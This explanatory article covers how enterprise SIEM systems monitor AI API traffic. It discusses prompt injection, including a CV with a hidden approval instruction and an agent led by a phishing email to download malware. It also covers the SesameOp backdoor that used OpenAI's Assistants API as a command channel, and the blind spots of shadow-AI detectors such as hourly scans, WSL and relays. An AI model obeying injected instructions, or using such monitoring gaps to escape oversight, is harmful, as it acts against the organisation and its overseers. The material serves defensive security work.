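# Monitoring AI API traffic and prompt injection in enterprise SIEM systems

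## How security monitoring works and what AI adds to it

Security information and event management (SIEM) systems collect logs from an organisation's computers, networks and online services in one place and search them for signs of attack. Laptops record who signed in and which programs ran, firewalls record which connections they allowed, and mail servers record who wrote to whom. Even a mid-sized company produces too many of these logs for people to read machine by machine. The SIEM converts the records to a common format and runs stored queries, known as detection rules, over them. A team of analysts, the security operations centre (SOC), investigates the matches.

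AI models have given these teams a new kind of activity to watch. Employees and company software now send text to models run by outside providers. Some of those models work as agents, which act in several steps by calling tools to open files, search the web or send email. A SOC wants to know whether this is happening, and whether someone has turned a model against the company by inserting instructions into the text it reads, an attack called prompt injection. It has to detect both with a SIEM system that was developed for much simpler events, such as failed logins.

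### From a failed login to an alert

When an employee mistypes a password, Windows records the failure as security event 4625, if an administrator has turned on login auditing. A small program on the machine then forwards the record to the SIEM. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* lists event 4625 among the records worth collecting, both from ordinary Windows machines and from the servers that check passwords for a whole network.

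Log collection determines what anyone can find later. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that forwards logs from only 10 of its 12 account servers. No detection rule can match events on the other two, because those events never reach the SIEM.

The next step, normalisation, converts records to common fields. One device labels a connection's source address "src_ip" and another labels it "sourceAddress", so a rule that searches for one label misses the other. Clocks in different time zones cause similar problems. Microsoft publishes a scheme for its own SIEM product, Sentinel, that gives every login record the same fields, whatever system produced it. The account goes in one field, the source address in another, and the reason for a failure in a third, chosen from a short fixed list that includes "Incorrect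 password". A separate field keeps the device's original wording. One rule can then cover unrelated systems and detect, for instance, that a single user has signed in to two of them from different countries.

The one failed login now in the SIEM triggers no alert, and it shouldn't, because people often mistype passwords. The SOC wants to know when a machine is guessing passwords, which shows up as a large number of failed logins. Elastic, a company that sells a SIEM, publishes its detection rules, and one of them, *Multiple Logon Failure from the same Source Address*, looks for this pattern. Its query takes failed logins over the network and discards those with a few failure codes that usually mean a misconfiguration, such as two computers whose clocks disagree. It groups the rest by target computer, source address and minute, and returns every group of 100 or more. The version dated May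 2026 also requires at least two different account names, which excludes repeated attempts to log in to one account with an old password.

Other rules join different kinds of event, which practitioners call correlation. Elastic's *Multiple Logon Failure Followed by Logon Success* (2020) matches five failures and then a success, from the same address to the same computer, all within five seconds. It needs far fewer failures than a rule that counts only failures, because the success suggests that the guessing worked. *Brute Force Authentication Failures with Multi-Platform Log Correlation* (2025), from MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a catalogue of attack techniques, covers the same pattern. Its example settings, which each organisation is meant to adjust, are 10 to 15 failures in 5 to 10 minutes. Nobody measured these thresholds, or that of a hundred failures in one minute, as the point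 where guessing begins. They are compromises between missing attacks and wasting time on false alarms, and Elastic tags its five-failure rule "Noise: High".

An alert is a match that goes to an analyst or to an automated system that sorts matches by urgency. Elastic gives the hundred-failure rule a medium severity and supplies a guide for the analyst, who checks the reason for the failures and the account names, determines whether the address is inside the company or on the internet, looks for other alerts on the same users and machine over the past 48 hours, and contacts the account's owner if necessary. The cause may well be harmless. For example, a service account (one used by a program, not a person) can fail to log in hundreds of times because its password has expired. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks in Generative AI Systems* (Alshammari and Alsaleh, 2026) uses the same example and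 states that a hundred failures from one user in sixty seconds indicate compromise. Elastic's list of harmless causes supports only the weaker conclusion that someone should investigate.

The rule can also miss events it should match. Windows sometimes leaves the source address blank, and the query skips those records because it needs an address. Misses like this result from too little data and insensitive rules. Teams that collect too much data and write loose rules get false alarms instead, and their tired analysts eventually overlook real threats. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers this second problem more common because security teams prefer to collect too much.

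### One request to a model API

An employee might write a short program to summarise emails from suppliers. The program sends each email, with a one-line instruction, to a model API, the network interface through which software sends prompts to an AI model and receives its answers. The computer first looks up the provider's network address by name, then opens an encrypted connection and sends the request, which contains a key that identifies the paying account, the name of the model, and the prompt. In some companies the request passes through an AI gateway, a server between applications and model APIs that can record, filter or block traffic. The provider runs the model and sends back the answer, which the program prints or acts on. A company can observe this round trip at four places.

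**Network equipment** such as firewalls, routers and web proxies (servers that relay staff's web traffic) records which computer connected to which address, when, and how much data moved. The name of the service is usually visible too, in the address lookup and in the opening message of the encrypted connection. The prompt is not visible because it is encrypted. A company can read it by using a proxy that decrypts traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again, but this takes work to set up and has consequences for privacy. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a specification from the internet standards body IETF, describes a way to encrypt the service's name as well, so that may also become hidden. Network monitoring is valuable because it needs no cooperation from the program. It can therefore expose shadow AI, the services and agents that people use without the organisation's approval, as long as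 the traffic crosses the company's network. Traffic from a phone on mobile data does not, so it goes unrecorded.

The text is readable at **the gateway or the application**. For every exchange, the gateway that Alshammari and Alsaleh built reports the session, a scrambled user identifier, the length of the prompt, the delay before the answer, whether the model refused, which tools it called, where any retrieved document came from, and the scores of other detectors. An application can also record whether each part of the prompt came from the developer, the user or an outside document, which is hard to reconstruct anywhere else. If an employee's program bypasses the gateway and calls the provider directly with its own key, the gateway doesn't log those calls, and its log gives no sign that anything is missing.

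**The provider's or cloud's log** covers requests made under the company's account wherever the program ran, including on a laptop at home. How much it records depends on the provider and the settings. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that logging in cloud services may be off by default, and that each application may have its own log format or none. The log does not show requests that employees make through private accounts, or what the program did with the answer after receiving it.

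Security software on an employee's computer can record which programs started and with what commands, which files they touched, which domain names they looked up and which connections they opened. Analysts can use these records to trace traffic to the program that sent it. A connection to a model provider might come from the browser, an approved assistant or a script unknown to the SOC, and the three can look much alike at the firewall. The software also records what happens afterward, such as a command that runs a second after the model's answer arrives. It does not normally record the prompt, and machines without the software provide none of these records.

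These places serve two different tasks. The first is to identify AI traffic from names, programs and patterns of connection, much as a SIEM already identifies other things. Most of the evidence for this is on the network and the computer. The second is to decide whether the content of the traffic, or what followed from it, is an attack. For that the SOC needs the text or the consequences, and the comparison with logins no longer holds. A failed login is already marked as a failure when it reaches the SIEM, because Windows has checked the password, but a prompt arrives with no such mark. A model that has just followed a stranger's instructions returns an ordinary, successful response, which looks the same in a connection log as the response of a model that did its job.

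### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Direct prompt injection is text that a user types to make a model disregard its developer's instructions. Suppose a shop instructs its chat assistant to discuss only orders and deliveries, and a customer tells it to forget about deliveries and write a limerick about cats. If the assistant writes the limerick, the injection has worked, though it has done no harm. The user who typed the text is the one attempting the injection, so analysts can identify the right account from a log that includes user names.

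In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user writes instructions into material that the model reads, such as an email, a document or a web page. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruitment system uses a model to score CVs against the job requirements, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview. If the model follows the instruction, the candidate has influenced the result without having access to the system.

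The recruiter in this story has done nothing unusual, and the log shows only a routine request under the recruiter's name. A rule that counts suspicious behaviour per user, as the login rules count failures per address, would flag the recruiter instead of the attacker. The possible harm also grows with what the model can do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes an agent that monitors email and downloads malware by following instructions in a phishing message.

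### Why the model has no fixed boundary

Security engineers have seen the general problem before in SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. An attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and a poorly written program inserts it into its own command and runs the result. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the input as a command, whatever it contains.

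David C argues that a language model has no place for such a separation. It receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV are all part of that sequence. Developers label the parts as system, user or tool output, and they train models to give some labels more weight than others. But the labels are also tokens in the sequence, and the weighting is a learned habit. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that labels and delimiters are useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

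*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests how reliably models use role labels. The study wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role labels and trained a small classifier to read the role from the model's internal activity. Because the text was the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When it was then given passages whose style and label disagreed, it assigned them to the role they sounded like. The label therefore does register inside the model, but style outweighs it when the two conflict. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

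A more theoretical argument comes from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A model turns every token into a list of numbers by means of a single table, so the word "please" yields the same numbers whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. Imagine an ideal observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it stems from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate that this observer can reach is

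*error = ½ × (1 − TV)*

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ. It is 0 if they have identical distributions, in which case the observer can only toss a coin, and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Only then does the error fall to zero. For single tokens the overlap is plain, because instructions and data share a vocabulary. In the deeper layers, where the numbers also reflect the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap and do not prove it.

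From this and two further premises, they conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection. The premises are that untrusted text feeds into the same calculation that produces decisions such as a refusal or a tool call, and that training covers finitely many wordings while a message can be encoded in endlessly many ways. The conclusion doesn't estimate how often protection fails, so it is consistent with a model that fails once in a million requests and with one that fails every day. It also doesn't cover designs that make the decision outside the model, such as a separate program that allows or blocks each tool call according to a fixed policy.

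The NCSC's David C reaches a similar conclusion using an old term, the confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and says security teams should expect prompt injection to remain a residual risk that no product removes. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate the attack the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. Whether or not that proves true, his advice is to use ordinary code, not a second model, to limit what the system can do, so that a model reading a stranger's email has no more privileges than the stranger. If the remaining risk is still too great, the job may not suit a language model.

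Monitoring is a second layer of defence behind those limits. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool use. He says failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack, and he warns against relying on blocking known phrases. A SIEM that follows this advice can help detect attacks, but it does not make the system immune to them.

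### Counting a detector's errors

A SOC needs to know how many attacks its detectors will miss and how many of their alerts will be false. Four measures describe this, and they are often confused. The *base rate* is the share of all events that are attacks. *Recall* is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless events that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged events that are attacks, which is the chance that an alert is real.

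The link between them is plain counting. Out of *N* events with base rate *b*, there are *N × b* attacks, and a detector with recall *r* flags *r × N × b* of them. The harmless events number *N × (1 − b)*, and with a false positive rate of *f* the detector flags *f × N × (1 − b)* of those. Precision is the real alerts divided by all the alerts, and *N* cancels out:

*precision = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))*

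A false positive rate of 1% therefore means that 1% of harmless events cause an alert, not that 1% of alerts are false. Where harmless events vastly outnumber attacks, false alerts can outnumber real ones. The formula shows that, for a small base rate, half of all alerts are false once *f* reaches about *r × b*. For even half its alerts to be real, a detector therefore has to raise false alarms on harmless events about as rarely as attacks occur. Precision measured in a laboratory test made up largely of attacks will fall at a company where attacks are scarce, as figures from one such test show below.

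A SOC can calculate its precision from its own records by counting how many closed alerts turned out to be real. Recall also depends on the attacks that nobody flagged, which are missing from those records, so recall figures nearly always come from tests with planted attacks. These figures are reliable only to the extent that the planted attacks resemble real ones.

The base rate also makes it harder to recognise attacks in AI traffic than to recognise the traffic itself. In a company where half the staff use an assistant, AI traffic is common, so a rule with a modest false positive rate still gives a usable list of who is using which model. Injection attempts are presumably a tiny fraction of the same requests, so a rule for detecting them with the same false positive rate would leave analysts with a queue of mostly harmless prompts.

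## Recognising model APIs by their network names

The easiest way to find AI traffic is to look at which servers a company's computers connect to. A program that uses OpenAI's models connects to api.openai.com, so anyone who knows that name can search the logs for it. The hard part is knowing enough names. Corelight, a company that sells network sensors, added over 80 AI services to its list in 2026, and its sensors recognise them using more than 100 domain-name rules. One provider often uses several domains, so Corelight merges them into a single entry for analysts. The services fall into 13 categories, including commercial model APIs, Chinese providers, coding assistants, meeting tools, agents and model hubs (sites from which people download models).

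### From a hostname to a label

Before each new connection, the employee's program for summarising supplier emails looks up the API's address with a Domain Name System (DNS) query. This query is normally unencrypted, so a network sensor can copy the name api.openai.com from it.

The name appears again in the opening message of the encrypted connection. Many websites can share one address, so the message identifies the requested site in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). The server needs this name to choose the right certificate, and the client usually sends it before encryption begins. The IETF calls it "perhaps the most sensitive information left unencrypted" in TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web traffic.

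Corelight's sensors are built on Zeek, an open-source program that reads and logs network traffic. The *ssl.log* page of Zeek's manual gives the example of a computer fetching a web page. The connection log records both addresses, a duration of 0.13 seconds, and 831 bytes sent and 34,650 received. A separate log of encrypted sessions records the TLS version and the server name, www.taosecurity.com. Both records carry the same connection identifier, so software can match the name to the byte counts. With the older TLS 1.2, the log also includes the server's certificate, which confirms the name. TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate, so the sensor has only the name that the client sent.

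SNI is better evidence of API use than a DNS query. Computers cache DNS answers, so one query may precede a single connection or fifty, and browsers look up some names that users never visit. SNI is tied to a specific connection and the amount of data it carried. Collecting both is still useful because either may be missing.

Next, the sensor compares the name with its patterns and writes the matching service into the log. According to Corelight's *Investigator Release Notes*, application labels appear in the connection log's "app" field. The sensor forwards the record to the SIEM, which has to convert it to common fields. In Elastic's scheme (Rust Digger hosts a copy), the SNI value also goes into a general field for the destination's domain.

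A SIEM may not be able to convert a new kind of log when the sensor first produces it, and until it can, rules written for the common fields cannot use that log. Corelight (2026) announced two new kinds of log in June, one that classifies devices and AI services and one that measures network performance. Google Cloud's *Change log for CORELIGHT* shows that Google's SIEM supported the device log starting June 1 but did not support the performance log until October 6.

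With the label in place, a short detection rule can return every connection to an AI service that is not on the company's approved list, grouped by computer and day, with the number of bytes sent. Most results should be recorded in an inventory without raising an alert. A SOC might reserve alerts for a service that nobody in the company has used before, or for an upload far larger than a typed question.

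### Three ways to build the inventory

Corelight's sensor reads a copy of the traffic and needs no software on the machines it monitors, so it can cover servers, printers and laptops that the IT department doesn't know about. But it identifies a machine by its network address, and the SOC needs another log to find out who was using that address at the time.

Microsoft and Cloudflare place their own service between the employee and the internet, which gives them the user's identity from the start. Microsoft's service is part of Entra, its identity and access product. It matches traffic against a catalogue of cloud applications that Microsoft already maintained for another security product. The catalogue covers chatbots, model APIs and online MCP servers, which offer tools and data to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Each application has a risk score based on general,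 security, compliance and legal factors. The administrator sees which employees used which AI applications, how often, and how many bytes went each way.

*Unmasking the Unseen*, by Kagan and Steinberger, describes Cloudflare's version, which also maps hostnames to applications and adds the user, the device's condition, the location and the bandwidth. An administrator marks each application as approved, unapproved or in review, and the gateway can enforce the decision. For an application in review, it might block file uploads but still let people type. Cloudflare's gateway can run without decrypting traffic, but these reports require decryption, which is a much bigger commitment than Corelight requires.

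None of these three descriptions gives a recall or false positive rate, so a buyer can't tell what share of AI services goes unrecognised. The length of a list is a poor substitute. Corelight's June announcement put its total at more than 180 AI services, while an earlier release, described in Corelight's *C2 detections, RDP insights and NDR at 100G*, covered only popular ones. The growth gives some indication of how much the shorter lists left out. F5's *SSL Orchestrator Advanced Use Cases* acknowledges that its starter list for F5's own proxy is "not even close" to exhaustive.

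### Matching the right part of the name

A list of names can produce false matches if the comparison is too loose. Searching for "openai.com" anywhere in the hostname finds api.openai.com, but also fakeopenai.com and openai.com.example.net, which could belong to anyone. The end of a hostname determines who is responsible for it, because whoever owns a domain controls the names to its left.

A stricter rule would reduce each hostname to its registered domain, the part that someone bought, and compare that with the list. api.openai.com becomes openai.com, and the two lookalike hostnames no longer match. The rule doesn't work well when a company uses models through a large cloud provider, because the registered domain is then amazonaws.com, azure.com or googleapis.com, which the provider also uses for services unrelated to AI. Google Cloud's *Supported products*, for example, lists bigquery.googleapis.com,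 the address of a data warehouse. Including googleapis.com in the list would count every BigQuery query as AI use, but leaving it out would omit Google's models from the inventory.

The solution is to list a longer ending and to require that it start at a dot or at the beginning of the hostname. Suricata's *Transformations*, from the manual of an open-source program that inspects network traffic, shows how to write this. Suricata puts a dot in front of the hostname and then searches for ".microsoft.com". This accepts windows.update.microsoft.com and rejects windows.update.fakemicrosoft.com, because the character before "microsoft" there is a letter. It still accepts maps.microsoft.com.au. The further keyword "endswith" removes that error by requiring the match to be at the end. Written out for a hostname *h* and a listed suffix *s*, the test is

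*"." + h ends with "." + s*

The table shows all three methods in use. The registered domain list contains openai.com, azure.com, amazonaws.com and googleapis.com, and the suffix list contains openai.com, openai.azure.com and the full Amazon hostname shown. "Acme" stands for any customer.

| Hostname | AI service? | Contains "openai.com" | Registered domain listed | Suffix matched at a dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
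| api.openai.com | Yes | Match | Match | Match |
| fakeopenai.com | No | False match | No match | No match |
| openai.com.example.net | No | False match | No match | No match |
| acme.openai.azure.com | Yes | Missed | Match | Match |
| bedrock-runtime.us-east-1.amazonaws.com | Yes | Missed | Match | Match |
| bigquery.googleapis.com | No | No match | False match | No match |

The suffix method gets every row right, but it needs care with names that contain a region. AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* gives the hostnames of Amazon's model service as `bedrock-runtime.<region>.amazonaws.com`. No suffix shorter than the full name separates the service from Amazon's other services in that region. The list therefore needs one entry per region, or a pattern in which a wildcard stands for exactly one part of the name. The service is also available at `bedrock-mantle.<region>.api.aws`,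 which is under a different registered domain.

Google's regional names cause a different problem. Google Cloud's *About accessing the Vertex AI API* puts the region first and joins it to the rest with a hyphen, as in us-central1-aiplatform.googleapis.com. The test for the suffix aiplatform.googleapis.com fails because the character before it is a hyphen. These names also need an entry for each region or a carefully limited wildcard. Product names are even less stable than hostnames. Google renamed Vertex AI in 2026, according to the *VertexAI* page of LiteLLM, a tool for calling many providers through one interface, but the hostname stayed the same. If a list stores labels separately from patterns, only the label needs to change.

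Security software vendors make matching errors too. In May 2026 Corelight fixed a bug in its web console's lookup of customers' domains, where acme.com could match acme.com.br. Suricata's "endswith" prevents this kind of error, though Corelight's bug was unrelated to recognising AI services.

### What decryption adds and what it costs

A hostname identifies a service but often shows very little about how someone is using it, because the connection encrypts the rest of the web address (the path), the account key and the prompt.

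Sometimes only the URL path distinguishes two different uses of a hostname. Microsoft serves several companies' models through its Foundry platform, at hostnames ending in services.ai.azure.com. Requests to Anthropic's Claude models go to a path beginning with "/anthropic", so a sensor that records only hostnames cannot distinguish them from requests to the platform's other models and agents. Google's data warehouse, BigQuery, offers an MCP server for agents at bigquery.googleapis.com/mcp. An agent calling this server and a reporting program querying the database may both appear as bigquery.googleapis.com.

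A proxy that decrypts traffic can read the URL path, the account key and the text. Depending on the provider, the model's name may be in the path or in the body of the request. On Microsoft's platform, the request contains the name of a "deployment", which the customer chooses, so an analyst who sees "test2" has to look up which model it refers to. If the company keeps a list of hashes of its own keys, a rule can flag any request to an approved provider that uses a different key. Proxies can also search prompts for material that shouldn't leave the company. Cloudflare's proxy checks for credit card numbers, personal data, internal project names and source code, and can block the request. These checks are designed to find leaks and would not catch a hidden instruction in a supplier's email.

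To do any of this, the proxy has to impersonate the provider. It presents the employee's computer with its own certificate for api.openai.com and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. An administrator must configure every machine to accept that certificate, and a contractor's laptop without the setting will fail to connect. Some programs accept only the provider's genuine certificate and stop working, so the company has to exempt them. Because the proxy also handles readable copies of passwords, account keys and private messages, it becomes a valuable target for intruders, and the company needs to decide who may read its logs, how long to keep them and which fields to mask.

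Many companies reduce these drawbacks by decrypting only some traffic. In F5's method, the proxy uses the list mentioned above to decrypt traffic to known AI addresses, passes it to inspection tools, and logs each request's sender, destination and time. Traffic to banking and medical sites can stay encrypted. But the proxy must recognise a service before decrypting its traffic, so it neither labels nor decrypts traffic to AI services missing from the list.

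### AI use that the names do not reveal

Aggregators are services that forward each request to one of many models. A company can observe its own connection to the aggregator, but not the aggregator's connection to the model. Corelight puts aggregators in their own category and regards them as a way to evade policy, since one harmless-looking connection may lead to any number of unapproved models. That is a fair reason to record them, but people also use aggregators to compare prices or to keep working when one provider fails. Cloudflare runs an aggregator for companies that want to control their AI use. In its example for Google's models, every request goes to gateway.ai.cloudflare.com, and the path contains the customer's account, the provider, the project and the model. Decryption would reveal these details. Without decryption, the SOC can record that someone used an aggregator, but has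 to ask the person or the aggregator for the rest.

AI features in approved software are harder to spot. When an employee presses a "summarise" button in a customer database, the browser connects to the database vendor, whose servers then send the data to a model. The company never connects to the model provider itself, so neither a longer list of network names nor decryption will reveal which provider received the data. That information has to come from the vendor. Netskope's *New Features and Enhancements January 9, 2025* (2025) describes fields that the security company added to its application catalogue to record whether each application uses generative AI, whether customers can turn it off, and whether the vendor trains models on their data. A SIEM can join these fields to its traffic records, but because they describe the application as a whole, they can't show whether a particular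 employee used the summarise button or only opened the database.

An employee's company and private accounts on the same chatbot connect to the same hostname, so the hostname can't be used to tell them apart. The company account may come with a contract about data, which the private one lacks. Microsoft's Azure is a partial exception because each customer's resource has its own hostname, such as acme.openai.azure.com. A company that knows the names of its own resources can flag traffic to anyone else's without decrypting it.

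A model that runs on an employee's own laptop sends no prompts over the network. Splunk's *From Discovery to Defense* describes how people eager to learn download programs that run models locally, without security teams' approval or knowledge. The download may leave a trace, since Corelight's list includes model hubs, but that trace doesn't show later use. A model on a shared server inside the company is easier to notice if a sensor sits between the server and its users. No public list of domains will include the server's name, so someone has to add it.

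Cloud networks can hide traffic from a company's firewall in a similar way. Amazon lets a program in its cloud reach models over a private connection that stays within Amazon's network. Google offers the same models through an internal address that the customer picks, or through an assigned name such as aiplatform-genai1.p.googleapis.com, which the regional patterns above would miss. The cloud provider's own records of model use are the better source for this traffic.

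Finally, Encrypted Client Hello, which the IETF published as a standard in March 2026, can hide the hostname. The real name travels inside an encrypted part of the opening message, and the readable part carries a general name that many sites behind the same provider can share. An observer still learns which provider the client connected to, but not which of its sites. In an example from Zeek's manual, which uses an earlier version of the technique, a browser visited a test site and the log recorded the addresses, duration and encryption settings, but no server name or certificate. The browser had also encrypted its DNS query, so there was no log entry for the lookup either.

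According to the IETF standard, administrators of managed machines can turn the feature off through central settings, if the browser or other program obeys them, or decrypt the traffic at a proxy. On unmanaged machines, the SOC has only the IP address, which many sites may share, and clues such as packet size and timing.

### SesameOp and the approved destination

These gaps all concern unrecognised AI use, but a correct label can also mislead, and the clearest case so far did not involve an AI model. Corelight makes a similar point in a post linked from its *From exposure to evidence*, where it distinguishes seeing shadow AI from knowing when it is a threat.

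In July 2025 Microsoft's incident response team investigated a break-in at an organisation where intruders had been present for several months, apparently to spy. The team found a backdoor, a program that lets intruders control a machine from outside. Backdoors have to fetch commands, and defenders often catch them because they contact an unfamiliar server. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025), published that November, explains that this one avoided the problem by fetching its commands from OpenAI.

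The backdoor received commands and returned results through OpenAI's Assistants API, which lets developers create custom assistants and store messages for them. It contained a key to an OpenAI account that the intruders are believed to have controlled. It requested the list of assistants in this account and read their description fields, which could hold one of three words. "SLEEP" made it wait. "Payload" meant that a stored message held a command, which the backdoor fetched, decrypted and ran. It then stored the encrypted output as a new message and created an assistant marked "Result" so that the intruders would know to collect it. OpenAI reviewed the account, found a limited number of API calls and no use of its models, and disabled the account and the key.

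A domain-based system would have labelled this traffic correctly, because the hostname was api.openai.com and the server was genuine. In a company that had approved OpenAI, a rule for unapproved services would not have raised an alert, and blocking by reputation would have done no better. Decryption would have helped somewhat by exposing an account key that wasn't the company's and calls to a part of the API that the company perhaps never used. The commands had a further layer of encryption, so a prompt filter would have found only scrambled text.

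Microsoft suggests a search that adds one more fact, the program that made the connection. Its query takes all connections to api.openai.com that security software recorded on the organisation's computers and groups them by the program's file name. For each program it counts the connections, the days on which they occurred and the number of computers involved. (The query accepts any name that ends in "api.openai.com", without requiring a dot in front. The omission is harmless here, because every such name still belongs to OpenAI.)

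The query returns a table, and an analyst has to judge whether anything in it is hostile. A browser contacting OpenAI from hundreds of laptops would be ordinary, but a developer's utility doing so every day from one server would deserve a closer look. SesameOp was loaded by this kind of program. The intruders made legitimate utilities from Visual Studio, Microsoft's tools for programmers, load their malicious files. The table would therefore have shown a familiar file name, and the analyst would have had to ask why that program needed OpenAI.

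## Recognising AI traffic by packet patterns and by the program that sent it

Microsoft's search for SesameOp added to each connection the name of the program that opened it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) takes this further with Agent Detector, an open-source program for Windows laptops that also links connections to programs and looks for agents the company has not approved, including home-made scripts that are not in any software inventory. Other researchers work from outside the laptop and try to recognise AI models from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets, which stay visible even when the hostname is hidden.

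### The traces an agent leaves on a laptop

Canale and Soulis sort agents and the software around them into nine classes. Five consist mostly of products: command-line coding agents, desktop agents, AI code editors, assistants inside ordinary editors, and browsers with a built-in agent. The other four are programs that run models locally, frameworks for building agents, home-made scripts, and supporting software such as MCP servers.

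Any of these can leave evidence in six layers: the software's identity (its file name and publisher), its running processes, its network connections, its installation records, its configuration files, and Windows' record of past use. On the test laptop, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code left evidence in all six. A home-made Python script that imitated an agent left only two traces, a connection to Anthropic and a command shell (the program that runs typed commands). Its file name appeared as python.exe, as it would for any other Python script.

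A rule could look for just those two traces, but ordinary developer software leaves them too. The command "npm install", for example, downloads packages over an encrypted connection and runs their installation scripts in a shell. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a service that has nothing to do with AI. Let *β(p)* stand for the behaviour of a program *p*, and *ι(p)* for its identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Programs *a* and *b* are twins if *β(a) = β(b)* but *ι(a) ≠ ι(b)*. For any detector *f* that uses only behaviour,

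*f(a) = f(b)*

If *a* is an agent and its match *b* is not, the detector either misses *a* or raises a false alarm on *b*. Canale and Soulis call this trivial and concede that real agents and scripts seldom match exactly. They did not test a detector that also measured timing, which might tell the two apart.

Agent Detector therefore starts by identifying the remote service. Windows keeps a table of open connections that gives the process and the remote address, but not the hostname, so the detector checks the DNS cache, where Windows stores recent lookups for a few minutes, against a catalogue of 184 AI hostnames and address ranges. It can skip this step for Anthropic, which publishes the addresses reserved for its API. If the process also has a shell or a script interpreter among its children or grandchildren, the detector reports a probable agent.

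Other rules cover agents that this one would miss. They detect programs listening on the ports that local models normally use, settings that redirect model requests to an unknown server, MCP servers, and automated browsers. The detector ignores connections from ordinary browsers and leaves those to the company's web proxy.

The detector runs every hour, takes about 0.15 seconds, and writes its findings to the Windows event log, where a SIEM can collect them. Every scan also produces a summary event, so if a laptop sends none for more than a day, someone may have removed the detector. The detector shows the user a notice about the company's AI policy, but doesn't read prompts or block anything.

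### Twelve synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads. The agents were scripts, and most of them contacted a real model API every five seconds with an invalid key, which the provider rejected. Each time, they also sent a harmless command to an open shell. No model responded to any of the agents. The harmless workloads were three behavioural twins, five ordinary developer tasks, and a script that had inherited an AI setting but didn't use a model.

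Each workload ran five times with a standard user's rights and five times with an administrator's. Agent Detector scanned three times per run, starting about eight seconds after launch. The table shows what happened in the majority of runs with a standard user's rights.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Agents detected (of 12) | False alarms (of 9) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name list | File names of known AI tools | 0 | 0 | None | 0.00 |
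| Interpreter rule | Script interpreter with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Any-program rule | Any program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Agent Detector | Identity of the AI service combined with other traces | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules raised false alarms on all three twins and on "npm install". They missed an agent that used a local model and another that controlled a browser instead of a shell. The interpreter rule also missed a script interpreter renamed updater.exe. Among the laptop's everyday software, the any-program rule flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop program.

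Agent Detector's perfect score needs several qualifications, most of which Canale and Soulis make themselves. It caught two of the agents in only three of five runs, and with administrator rights it caught 11 of the 12. Earlier versions raised a false alarm on one of these harmless workloads and missed four of these agents, but the researchers fixed both problems before the final test. The score also counts one agent that the detector identified only by its connection, which shows that a program uses a model but not that it acts on the answers.

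The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 0.74 to 1.00. The false-alarm rate is even less certain because the test included only nine harmless workloads. A detector that wrongly flags one workload in ten would still flag none of the nine 39% of the time. The results are good evidence that behaviour alone is not enough, but a company can't use them to estimate how many false alarms to expect from a thousand laptops.

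### What an hourly scan misses

The test scanned each agent within seconds of its start, while the DNS cache still held the provider's name. Canale and Soulis tested separately how long this advantage lasts. They used OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq, which sit behind content delivery networks whose addresses also serve unrelated websites. Each synthetic agent kept one connection open for six minutes while the detector scanned every 15 seconds.

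The detector identified the service in 168 of 288 scans, and never after 295 seconds. OpenAI's name stays in the cache for at most a minute, and in one of three repetitions the detector never identified OpenAI. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that keeps one connection to such a service open. This problem doesn't affect connections to Anthropic's reserved addresses.

Agents that connect intermittently are also hard to detect. One synthetic agent called Anthropic's API every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. Of 40 scans at random moments, 15 found the agent, and only four of those found the connection and a shell together. If the API had been behind a content delivery network, only those four would have counted, because the detector assigns low confidence to connections to shared addresses.

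The detector missed three further cases completely. One was a script that ran for five seconds and finished before the scan. Another ran inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine on Windows. Windows doesn't list the virtual machine's processes or connections. The last reached its model through a relay, a server that forwards requests. The relay's address was in the script but not in the catalogue.

### A hostname lookup followed by a shell

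Continuous logging would avoid the problem of scanning at the wrong moment. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool for Windows, can record each program that starts (event 1), each network connection (event 3), and each DNS lookup and the process that made it (event 22). Canale and Soulis suggest a detection rule that matches when a process looks up a model's hostname and then starts a shell.

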